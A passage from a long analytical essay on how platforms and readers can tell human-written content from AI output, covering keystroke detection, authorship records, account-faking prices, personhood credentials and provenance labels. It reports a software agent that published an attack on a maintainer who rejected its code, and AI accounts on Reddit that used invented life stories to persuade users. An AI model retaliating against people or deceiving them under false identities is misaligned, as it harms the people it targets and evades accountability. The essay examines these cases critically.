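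For a more direct comparison, Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, asked 69 university students in Korea to answer questions in three ways: unaided, by rewording ChatGPT's answers, and by retyping ChatGPT's answers word for word. They trained several models on some students' keystrokes and tested them on other students'. The models recognised 94–100% of the retyped answers and 71–87% of the reworded ones, but misjudged 5–17% of the unaided answers. Eighteen human judges who saw only the text recognised just 49% of the retyped answers and 42% of the reworded ones.

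This doesn't contradict Condrey's objection, which was to tests trained to tell people from programs. Roh and colleagues gave their models examples of people copying. But when they trained the models that relied on exact key timings with easy questions and tested them on hard ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Models that relied on pauses, bursts and deletions were more accurate, at 81–87%. A site that collected training data from restaurant reviews could not assume that the same model would work on political essays.

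*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were copied with the share of copied texts that the model flagged. Two models scored 97–99% in structured tests on older collections, where the copying consisted of people retyping a Steve Jobs speech or their own earlier writing. On answers that students had reworded from ChatGPT and similar tools, the same models scored about 76%, and a neural network reached 87%. The first two models also did substantially worse on forged typing, although training on forged examples helped. Bucknell University's *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-Assisted Academic Dishonesty* describes the relevant typing patterns as difficult to replicate by copying or paraphrasing, which is fair for copying,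 but a score of 76% gives little support for the claim about paraphrasing.

Even the good error rates would cause trouble on a review site. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviewers reword a chatbot's text and the other 900 write their own. The best overall model in the Korean study would flag about 85 of the 100 and 43 of the 900, so about a third of the reviewers it flagged would have written their own reviews. Fewer than 2% of the reviews that passed would be reworded chatbot text. A good typing record is therefore much stronger evidence that someone composed a review than a bad one is that they didn't, and Condrey is right to want writers to offer their records voluntarily.

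These figures also come from favourable conditions, since both groups disabled pasting into the answer box and their participants had agreed to the logging and had no reason to disguise what they were doing. These conditions can't be assumed when someone types a review on their own phone. Logging may still discourage casual cheating. Roh and colleagues describe a programming course in which students who had to submit keystroke logs felt less tempted to plagiarise and plagiarised slightly less.

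### Marks that rest on a promise

A complete writing record would be cumbersome for a novelist. At Condrey's default interval, a book that took 1,000 hours to write would produce 120,000 checkpoints. The proposal requires a new file once the current one passes 1,000 checkpoints, so the novelist would need about 120 linked files.

The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, uses a declaration instead. Its Human Authored certification lets authors put a mark on a book after stating that a person wrote the text. The Guild allows minor help, such as spelling and grammar checks. Condrey objects that the certification relies entirely on the author's word. Condrey makes the same complaint about Amazon, which requires people who publish through its Kindle service to disclose AI-generated content but cannot verify that they do.

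The objection is correct, but a promise can still matter. Quince's reputation deterred cheating when the gain was smaller than pV, where p is the chance of exposure and V is the value of the record. The mark raises V because a certified author who lied would lose more if exposed, having made a specific false statement to readers and to the Guild, which could withdraw its permission to use the mark. But the mark barely changes p, since nobody examines drafts or watches the author work. It gives an author with a career to protect another reason to be honest, but someone who publishes forty books a month under invented names has much less to fear.

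The video network DiVine has a "Human Made" label that draws on data about the video file and the phone that captured it, collected by software called ProofMode. This evidence is better than a bare declaration, but it supports a narrower claim than "Human Made." A phone can film a monitor, and a person can read a chatbot's script to the camera, so a video with a human performer may still have words that no human wrote.

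### Dictation, translation and editing

These schemes work best when one person types one text from beginning to end, but many people don't write that way. If Quince composes the review aloud and the phone transcribes it, Quince is the author of every word but has pressed no keys. Condrey acknowledges that the typing test has no signal in this case. The test also works poorly for people with motor impairments, whose pauses may reflect the effort of moving, and for people writing in a second language, who may pause over difficult words even when only copying. The proposed standard includes an "assistive mode" but leaves it optional.

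Translation is harder to classify. Suppose Quince writes the review in Portuguese and a language model turns it into English. A record of the Portuguese draft would be good evidence that Quince composed something, but the English reader sees the model's words. If a human had translated the review, the English text would have two human authors, although the translator's keystrokes might well resemble those of somebody rewording a source. Desai and colleagues distinguish between ideas and prose, and by that distinction the machine translation combines Quince's ideas with a model's prose. Calling it simply human or simply AI-generated would leave out what the reader most needs to know.

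Abbas and colleagues describe a common approach in which platforms label content as either created and uploaded by a person or generated entirely by the system. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios takes a more useful approach because it settles who gets credit without having to define when a corrected sentence stops being human. Under the agreement, AI-generated material can't count as "literary material" for purposes of credit, and studios have to tell writers when material they hand over contains it.

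The writing-record proposals are meant to record each contributor's work separately. In the first draft of *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), people, AI agents and editing programs would each sign their own insertions, deletions, moves and replacements. In the later draft, AI tools would issue signed receipts for their contributions, and a ratio of human to machine effort would then be calculated. A reader could learn far more from this than from a badge, for example that Quince wrote the review and a model shortened the third paragraph.

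This works only if the tools take part. A chatbot on another device issues no receipt, and Quince can type in its suggestions by hand. The effort ratio is also a poor measure of authorship. If a chatbot supplied the verdict on the lamb in ten words and Quince typed 590 words of description around it, Quince would get credit for nearly all the effort, but the chatbot would have provided the judgement people read reviews for. A list of who did what would be better, even if much of it rested on the author's word.

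### The agent that attacked a maintainer

MJ Rathbun is the strongest example for the view that readers should care less about composition and more about who answers for a text. This software agent published a post attacking the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. There was never much doubt that software had composed the post. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, called the code clearly AI-generated and noted that the account's profile was full of the crab and shrimp emoji associated with OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent. Knowing this did not help Shambaugh much. He needed someone who could withdraw the post, explain it and stop it from happening again, but according to the incident summary in AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh*, nobody had identified the operator.

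The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the affair a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between several AI models. The Decoder also reports that the operator claims not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared, and has apologised to Shambaugh.

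An anonymous author risks little by apologizing. Shambaugh can't easily check the operator's story, and the operator can start another agent without anyone connecting it to the first. Shambaugh would have been no better off if the operator had personally typed every word of the attack under the same false name, so proof of human composition would not have helped him.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports that some of the press coverage contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI system had invented. This was a second false account of him, but he at least knew where to complain, because a news outlet has a name, an editor and a reputation to lose. This is why arXiv holds authors responsible for AI-generated errors regardless of who typed them.

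Rathbun also poses a problem for this view. If the operator is telling the truth, no person composed or approved the post, whereas somebody who signs a chatbot's letter has at least had the chance to read it. Making operators responsible for everything their agents publish, much as owners are responsible for their dogs, would solve this. But it would require a way to find the operator, which a personhood credential alone would not provide.

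People who want a human mind behind the words can reply that they want more than answerability. Matplotlib rejected code from the agent Rathbun under a policy that requires human contribution. The code was for a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark small jobs that newcomers can learn from. Good code from an agent with a named and responsible owner would still have defeated that purpose, because no newcomer would have learned anything. Similarly, a teacher has no use for a student's essay itself and sets it so that the student will think about the subject.

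Readers of criticism, memoirs and personal letters also want the writer's own impressions, which a writer can't supply just by taking responsibility for a text. Suppose a restaurant critic publishes a chatbot's review under their own byline after checking and agreeing with every sentence. Defenders of answerability would say that the critic has made the judgement their own. They have a point, since people sincerely adopt words that editors and speechwriters supply. But agreeing with a judgement is easier than reaching one. The critic might have noticed something different about the lamb if they hadn't read the chatbot's paragraph first, so someone who reads the critic for their taste learns only that they agreed with the review.

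Which of the two matters more depends on what the reader wants from the text. For an accusation, a safety warning or a scientific result, it matters more that someone can be made to correct it. When the text is supposed to show what a particular person thought, learned or felt, a signature from someone who takes responsibility for it is not enough. Quince's review belongs partly to both groups, because the restaurant needs someone to answer for a false complaint and the diner wants the opinion of a person who tasted the food. A record of the writing process would help the diner only a little, because Quince could compose an account of a dinner that never took place, with natural pauses and corrections.

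## What it costs to fake each kind of proof

One person can fake a restaurant review in an evening with a single account. A restaurant owner who wants a thousand positive reviews needs a thousand accounts that look like they belong to different diners, and the price of those accounts depends on how the site checks its members.

Suppose each attempt to get a false account past the check costs c, and a share s of attempts succeed. The site removes a share b of the false accounts each month, the owner replaces them, and keeping each one going costs w a month. Over T months, one false reviewer costs

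(c/s)(1 + bT) + wT

Someone caught using an account to fake human authorship loses only the price of another account, unless the old one had readers or a reputation that money can't quickly replace.

### Phone numbers, old accounts and votes

Many sites check new members by texting a code to their phones, and vendors will pass this check for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these fees for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 for an American account, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

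Cheap verifications often fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%. If both charged $0.26 per attempt, a verified account would cost $1.24 from the first and about $0.29 from the second.

Prices also depend on whether the operator needs a number from a particular country. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election unnoticed. Phone checks would therefore protect a Tokyo restaurant guide much more if it accepted only Japanese numbers.

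Votes and comments are cheaper still. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index cites research by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments.

The available prices for old accounts come from sellers, who may not deliver what they advertise. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists some from 2 November. A new Reddit account cost 9 cents and one registered in 2022 cost 56 cents, so about four years of age added less than 50 cents. A single post from an account with at least 500 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, cost $15. Aging an account takes little more than waiting, but somebody has to earn the karma.

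### Standing earned by machines

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that a language model can earn reputation. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the team's own summary, describes three methods of writing the replies, one of which the researchers assigned to each post at random. In the first, models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher read every comment before it went up.

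| Replies | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Based on the post alone | 17% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but these rates cover only the 478 that the posts' authors or moderators did not later delete. If people were more likely to delete posts after some kinds of reply than others, the rates could be misleading. The personalised replies did only slightly better than the generic ones, so the difference may be due to chance.

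The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, which is the most important finding for reputation. According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas. The researchers report that no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. Some readers may have suspected it and kept quiet, but the accounts' standing still grew. Users on this forum give karma for persuasive comments, which a model can write. If the researcher spent two minutes reviewing each comment, the review took about 60 hours, and a less careful operator could skip it.

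The experiment also harmed people's trust in the forum, and its members had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Novaknown, Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and Reddit made formal legal demands of the team.

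The team defended its secrecy by saying that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being watched. That is a real weakness in those studies, but it hardly justifies the accounts' made-up life stories, which weren't needed to find out whether a machine could earn karma. Novaknown reports that the false identities included a rape victim and a domestic violence shelter worker.

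A check for a human operator would probably not have stopped the experiment because, as Novaknown points out, a researcher was behind each account and could have passed Reddit's checks. A one-account-per-person rule would have limited how many accounts the team could run, but each account could still have earned a good record.

### A badge for $7.99 a month

Some sites sell a sign of trust directly. In November 2022, Twitter (now X) began selling its blue checkmark to anyone for $7.99 a month. For 13 years, the mark had meant that the company had confirmed who ran an account. Buyers impersonated LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others, and Twitter paused sales after two days. When it resumed them in December, it required a phone number and an account at least 90 days old.

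The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the checkmark. The rest concerned access to data and X's records of advertisements.

X told the Commission that it intended the paid checkmark to indicate "that a real human operates an account". The Commission found that the mark showed only that the account had a working phone number and credit card and that X had not caught it impersonating anybody. X said people reviewed every application to some degree. The Commission calculated from the number of reviewers and applications that reviewers could spend an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each application.

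The Commission objected that X combined weak checks with the word "verified" and a badge that looked almost the same as before. Users had to click three times to reach an explanation of what the badge now meant. X also ranked paying members' replies higher without telling readers that those members had paid for this. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026) argues on behalf of European consumer groups that clearer wording would not be enough and that X should change how its algorithm treats the badge.

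X replied that users knew of the change from wide press coverage, that no verification system is perfect, and that the law does not require platforms to verify anyone. It also criticized the Commission's main survey, in which more than half of respondents thought the badge still required proof of identity. The survey was small, American and conducted soon after the change, so X is right that it cannot show how many Europeans were misled later. But X had done no research on what users thought the badge meant, and a platform can mislead people by calling accounts verified even if the law does not require it to verify them.

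The fee may have deterred some people. An expert interviewed by the Commission said that an extra $8 per account could work against some kinds of spam but would be trivial for governments running influence campaigns. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

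### Renting a real person

Personhood credentials are harder to produce in bulk because each one needs a person who has not enrolled with that issuer before. The restaurant owner can still pay people to enrol. Gizmodo cites reports that in 2023, buyers in China, where World's app was not available, were getting verified World IDs from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World told The Block that in "a few hundred instances", people had received incentives to sign up for an ID that then went to someone else's app.

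The Orb examined a living person it had not scanned before, so nobody had to forge an iris. Its cryptography then protected a credential that someone else controlled. The people in these reports were paid, but the scan would not distinguish them from people acting under threat.

The $30 price also reflects what World was offering. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* reports that buyers wanted a sign-up reward then worth about $20. They presumably also expected further rewards or a rise in the value of World's cryptocurrency. Anyone who sold an ID gave up those rewards. A credential that only opens accounts on a review site might be much cheaper to rent, since a holder who never writes reviews gives up nothing.

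Other systems have had the same problem. Idena, a network without a central issuer, asks all its members to solve puzzles at the same moment, so one person can't solve them for two accounts. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) describes how an operator got around this by paying validated people for the use of their accounts. State documents don't prevent resale either. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers, lists a Chinese wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts that have already passed a real-name check.

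Humanity Protocol shows a different weakness. It had verified only about one million of its nine million Human IDs, and its founder, Terrance Kwok, said that "quite a lot" of the IDs were bots. Humanity Protocol had said earlier that more than eight million users reserved an ID by signing up and referring others, before it began verifying people with palm scans, so the unverified IDs were reservations rather than forged credentials. DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets* first called all the unverified users bots, then corrected this because some could be real people who had not completed the check.

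The company had planned to give away 1.2 billion tokens, which gave people a reason to create as many IDs as they could. Claiming a share required a palm scan, but the company's website still displayed a count of more than six million IDs above a line about growing "one human at a time". A review site that accepted any Human ID would have admitted accounts that nobody had checked, so it would need to require proof of a palm scan.

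### The cost of 1,000 false reviewers

These prices allow a rough comparison if we assume that the site removes a tenth of the false accounts each month and that the owner replaces them at the original price, which does not change with quantity. We also assume that writing the reviews costs nothing, that each check operates alone, and that all credentials come from one issuer and allow one account each.

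No research gives a price for vouching, so $20 per vouch is an assumption. It is a member's expected loss if a bad vouch carries a one-in-ten chance of losing an account worth $200.

Suppose each newcomer needs vouches from three members. If members can vouch as often as they like, someone creating false accounts has to buy only six vouches. The first account needs three, the second needs two because the first can vouch for it, and the third needs one. After that, the false accounts can vouch for any new ones. If each member can vouch only once, 1,000 false accounts need 3,000 vouches but can supply only 999, because the last account to join has no one left to vouch for. The owner has to buy the other 2,001.

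| Check | Price used, and its basis | 1,000 reviewers at the start | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | $0.26 per attempt, the US average (University of Cambridge); 90% success assumed | $289 | $636 |
| Account age | $0.555 each, a seller's advertised price (Novaknown) | $555 | $1,221 |
| Vouching, no limit | $20 per vouch, assumed | $120 | $120 |
| Vouching, one per member | $20 per vouch, assumed | $40,020 | $88,020 |
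| Paid badge | $7.99 a month (European Commission); replacements assumed to cost nothing extra | $7,990 | $95,880 |
| Personhood credential | $30 each, a reported 2023 resale price (Gizmodo) | $30,000 | $66,000 |

At these prices, a credential costs about a hundred times as much as a phone check. Even if the $30 figure is far too high and a credential costs only $3, it would still cost ten times as much. If the site accepts only Japanese phone numbers, a $30 credential costs between five and six times as much as a phone check.

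The two rows for vouching differ by a factor of more than 300, although the price of a vouch is the same. The difference depends on whether false accounts can create more false accounts. The figure for unlimited vouching also assumes that the site does not trace and remove everyone a bad account vouched for. Doing so could remove the owner's whole network at once, but the site would have to record who vouched for whom, and some honest newcomers would lose their accounts too.

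The paid badge costs the most over a year, but it is the weakest evidence that the reviewers are different people, because one person can buy a thousand badges without involving anyone else. Honest members also pay the full fee every month, while enrolling for a credential may require only a visit.

Porobov suggests replacing guesses like these with a market test. The organisers put up a pool of money, and any member can claim a set sum by permanently marking their own identity as false. The organisers slowly raise the sum until many members cash out together, and that sum is taken as the price of a false identity. Porobov is promoting a protocol built for this purpose, but the idea would give a review site better evidence than a three-year-old resale price. A poor but genuine member might also take the money, so the test measures willingness to sell an identity as well as the difficulty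 of faking one. This is an advantage for a review site, which has to worry about both.

Porobov claims, less convincingly, that three independent verifications are worth roughly the sum of their prices. The owner could hire one person to pass all three in an afternoon, and that person might charge less than three times the price of one.

### Making a sold identity harder to keep

If the site repeats the check by asking each holder to appear on camera once a month, the owner has to keep paying the people who enrolled instead of paying them once. At an assumed $5 per appearance, 1,000 reviewers would cost another $60,000 a year. The owner may also be unable to find people who sold their IDs and moved away. But honest reviewers would have to appear every month too, and many would probably stop reviewing.

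Revocation helps only after someone notices a sale. World says it found its cases by monitoring for suspicious activity. Such monitoring would be difficult on a review site, because the design that stops an issuer from following Quince between sites also stops it from seeing that 1,000 rented credentials have all joined the same site. The site can see the accounts and may notice that they praise the same restaurant, but it can't tell from their codes who holds the credentials.

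Caps work best when a site accepts few issuers. If it accepts five and one person can enrol with all of them, the owner needs only 200 people for 1,000 accounts. If each person charged $30 for the whole set, the starting cost would fall from $30,000 to $6,000. A site could accept fewer issuers, but that would exclude people who can't or won't enrol with the remaining ones.

Governments can also make phone checks more expensive to fake. In April 2025, Britain banned SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards used to sell fake verifications. Vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties. But the University of Cambridge researchers found that sellers operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries, so a national ban may mostly change which numbers are for sale.

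### Many strangers or one known source

These figures support the view that cryptography does better at scale, provided that "cryptography" means a credential limited to one per person. A signature alone doesn't limit the number of accounts, since anyone can make a thousand key pairs for free. In the table, strictly limited vouching costs even more to fake than credentials, although this depends on the assumed price of a vouch. The protection comes from having to find another person for each account, and cryptography lets a site enforce that limit without learning who the people are.

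Credentials are less effective against small frauds. The restaurant owner's forty accounts would cost about $12 with phone checks and $1,200 with credentials. Some restaurants would pay $1,200 for a better rating, but few would pay $66,000 a year for a thousand reviewers. A government might readily pay either amount. It would also have enough people to recruit from, since 1,000 people are one in 17,900 of those who had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to the company's figures in Axios. A million false reviewers would require one in 18, and the price would surely rise long before a fraud reached that size.

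The advantage also disappears if the issuer fails. Porobov's formula for the price of forgery spreads an attacker's fixed costs over the number of false identities. Ignoring profit, the cost of each is

c + F/n

where c is the cost of making one more, F is the fixed cost and n is the number made. Hiring people keeps c near $30 however many the owner wants. But suppose a corrupt employee at an issuer took $100,000 to approve a million people who do not exist. Then c would be almost nothing and each credential would cost 10 cents, less than an American phone check. A site that relies on one issuer therefore has strong protection until that issuer fails, and then almost none.

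For a single known source, reputation usually protects better against dishonesty than a credential does. Someone who rents out a $30 credential with a one-in-ten chance of losing it expects to lose $3. Quince, whose standing is worth $1,980, would expect to lose $198 at the same odds and so would need a much larger bribe. This holds only if readers would eventually find out and Quince couldn't buy an equally trusted account. The researchers who ran the Zurich accounts had no such stake, because they planned from the start to abandon the accounts.

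A new pseudonym with a good record is weaker evidence of a human author than it looks, because a machine may have earned the record in a few months. Reputation is stronger evidence for Carl Bovis's bird photographs, since an impostor would need years to build the same relationship with a long-time follower.

Pretending to be Bovis takes far less time than building a reputation. The people who impersonated Eli Lilly in 2022 used the company's name and bought a badge for $7.99. A source's record protects readers only if they can tell which account belongs to the source. A signature made with a key that readers already associate with the source would let them distinguish the real account from a copy, and an impostor would have to steal the key to forge it.

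## Whether the signals reach readers and change their judgement

A signature can help readers tell the real Eli Lilly from an impostor only if the platform keeps the signature and shows them what it means. Quince's photograph of the lamb also depends on platforms, because although the phone signs it correctly, most people will see a copy that a website has resized and compressed.

### What platforms keep and show

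In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded one video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and none of them kept the manifest. One video is a small sample, but platforms also did poorly in a larger test that month. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the provenance data but sometimes use it only internally.

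Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, asked each of ten generators for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files from an empty account, with only the eight videos going to YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

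| Platform | AI files labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | AI files labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram may have improved a great deal in six months, or the results may differ because the two tests used different generators. Indicator found that the uploading device also affected results. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

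In September, 15 of the 17 files carried hidden signals that freely available tools could read, so the generators were not the main problem. The other two files, from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. Without the Luma files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, so they still missed about a third of the uploads that carried readable signals.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original provenance signals were gone. The signals that survived were ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect, such as Google's SynthID watermark. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its own label to the downloaded file.

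Both sets of researchers uploaded only AI-made files, so their figures don't show how often a platform would tell viewers that a signed photograph came from a camera. Signed photographs probably lose their manifests too, because there is no obvious reason why software that strips the manifest from an AI video would keep the one in Quince's photograph. The loss would also hurt Quince more, because an ordinary photograph lacks the watermark that can still identify an AI video. On the other hand, Quince wants the manifest to survive, whereas someone passing off a fake wants to remove it.

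Deliberate removal may partly explain why platforms do worse with real-world posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined a random 500 by hand. Of those, 400 came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". These 400 included 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered content that a viewer could take for authentic. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform's AI label. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

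A missing AI label is therefore weak evidence of a human author. Suppose half the posts on a site are machine-made, and the site labels a third of them and none of the human posts. An unlabelled post then has a 60% chance of being human, compared with 50% for a post picked at random. If the site labelled 61% of the machine-made posts, the rate in the upload test, the chance would be 72%.

Platforms may also put AI labels on human work, but these audits could hardly measure this. Five posts in the hand-checked sample carried an AI label although the coders found no clear sign of AI. Either the coders missed the use of AI or the platforms mislabelled human work, and it is impossible to tell which from the posts alone.

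### What readers do with a label

Readers first have to see the label. In the large sample, Instagram displayed 60% of its AI labels directly and YouTube 82%. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Experiments usually put the label in plain view, so they measure how it affects people who have noticed it.

A label can change how readers judge a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults. Half saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same article without a label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether labels affect credibility. This result is more convincing because a probability sample represents the population better than a group of volunteers does.

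Readers may also treat a label about origin as a verdict on truth. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment to test this. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), in a review of label research, reports that with these kinds of posts, labelling AI images made people believe the false claims beside them less, as intended. But it also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones.

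That last effect matters most for marks of human authorship. A real photograph of a flood can accompany a lie about where the flood happened, and readers seem to have found the lie somewhat more believable because no AI label appeared. A "human" badge on Quince's review might likewise make the review more believable, even if the dinner it describes never took place. The effect could be weaker in an ordinary feed, since the participants knew that their task was to identify false claims and presumably paid more attention than someone scrolling. Still, *Belief in False Information* (2026), a research review, concludes that warning labels reduce belief but can lead people to trust the labels even when they are inaccurate.

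Some older experiments tested positive signals more directly. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that provenance details for pictures and videos often led people to doubt deceptive media, but that incomplete or invalid records sometimes made them disbelieve honest media as well. *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya and colleagues, 2019) found that a verified badge on an unfamiliar Twitter account had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) found that making a headline's publisher more prominent had little effect on whether people believed the headline.

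These results suggest that a badge or a source's name does little to help readers judge whether a claim is true. They are weaker evidence about authorship, because the participants were judging claims, and before 2023 few of them had much reason to wonder whether a person had written a tweet. The badge experiments were also done before Twitter decided to sell the badge. None of the three studies tested a record like Quince's, which a regular reader comes to know over years of eating at the restaurants Quince recommends.

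### The arithmetic of a badge

An AI label and a human badge give people opposite incentives. Several studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that people engage less with content labelled as AI, so creators have a reason not to disclose it. This matters because creators themselves applied about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. A human badge gives people who have no right to it a reason to seek it, so its value depends heavily on how many of them get one.

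Let h be the share of posts that people composed, x the share of human posts that carry the badge, and y the share of machine posts that carry it. The chance that a person composed a post with a badge is

P(human, given a badge) = hx / (hx + (1 − h)y)

and for a post without one it is

P(human, given no badge) = h(1 − x) / (h(1 − x) + (1 − h)(1 − y))

If people wrote 500 of 1,000 reviews and machines wrote the rest, and 30% of the human reviews and 3% of the machine ones carry the badge, then 150 human reviews and 15 machine reviews have badges. A badged review is human with probability 150/165, or about 0.91. The other 350 human reviews and 485 machine reviews have no badge, so an unbadged review is human with probability 350/835, or about 0.42. The table shows how these probabilities change under other conditions.

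| Situation | Human posts with badge | Machine posts with badge | Chance a badged post is human | Chance an unbadged post is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of posts are human | 30% | 3% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| The same, but platforms lose two-thirds of badges | 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| The same, but machines get badges more easily | 30% | 15% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| The same, but most people have a badge | 90% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.09 |
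| Only a tenth of posts are human | 30% | 3% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

If platforms drop badges at random, readers see fewer of them, but each remaining badge is as strong evidence as before. Badges on machine posts do far more damage. Machine posts here also include any chatbot-written review that a real customer posts under a genuine credential. A badge based only on a check of the account holder would not exclude those reviews, so 3% would be a very optimistic figure for it.

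The last row shows that even a fairly selective badge leaves much doubt on a site where machines write most of the content. The badge multiplies the odds of a human author by ten, but from a starting point of one to nine, that raises the probability only to about 53%.

### Honest people without a badge

In the first case, 350 of the 500 human reviewers have no badge. A reader who assumed that every unbadged review came from a machine would be wrong about 42% of them. A missing badge should lower the reader's estimate of the probability that a review is human only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.42, but the experiments on AI labels suggest that readers may overreact.

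People without a badge become worse off as more people get one. When 90% of the 500 human reviewers have a badge, the other 50 may have written every word themselves, but their reviews appear among 485 unbadged reviews from machines. Readers then have good reason to ignore unbadged reviews, because 91% of them come from machines. This makes the harm difficult to prevent by educating readers.

Readers may also come to doubt genuine evidence. Ferrara (2026) warns in *The Generative AI Paradox* that as synthetic media spreads, audiences can rationally default to suspicion, which benefits people who dismiss authentic evidence as fake. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned media as signatures spread, and suggest that checking tools might eventually display a notice when they cannot establish where a file came from. The notice would be accurate, but a reader who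 already distrusts unsigned pictures may well take it as a warning.

### Making real pictures look fake

A hostile person can also use the signals against an honest one. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

Suppose the restaurant owner wants to discredit Quince's photograph of a hair in the lamb. The owner opens it in an AI editing program and erases a crumb at the edge of the plate. The program saves a copy with a watermark and a signed manifest that records an AI edit, and the owner circulates that copy. A checking tool that reads only the watermark reports that AI generated or modified the picture. Every signal is genuine, but diners may conclude that the hair never existed.

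The owner can play a similar trick with a detector. They can generate a picture that closely resembles Quince's, run it through the detector, and publish the result, which correctly identifies that picture as synthetic, as if it applied to the original. According to Young and colleagues, people increasingly use detection results to dismiss authentic content.

An attacker can make a fake look real by generating a picture, removing its manifest and watermark, and signing it with a certificate stolen from a device, along with a claim that a camera captured it. A checking tool can warn viewers if someone has reported the theft and the tool's trust list is up to date, but the Nikon case showed that this warning can come months late. Without it, even a thorough tool will display the false record. A simpler attack, which needs no certificate, is to change the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata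 so that, for example, an old flood appears to be happening today.

Young and colleagues propose that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results, which require the file to match a valid manifest exactly. Such a tool would not show the flood's unsigned date. For Quince's photograph, it would show a thumbnail of the original and mark the region the owner edited, so viewers could see that the edit removed the crumb and left the hair. Investigators and journalists could still see the weaker signals, because they know how to weigh them against other evidence.

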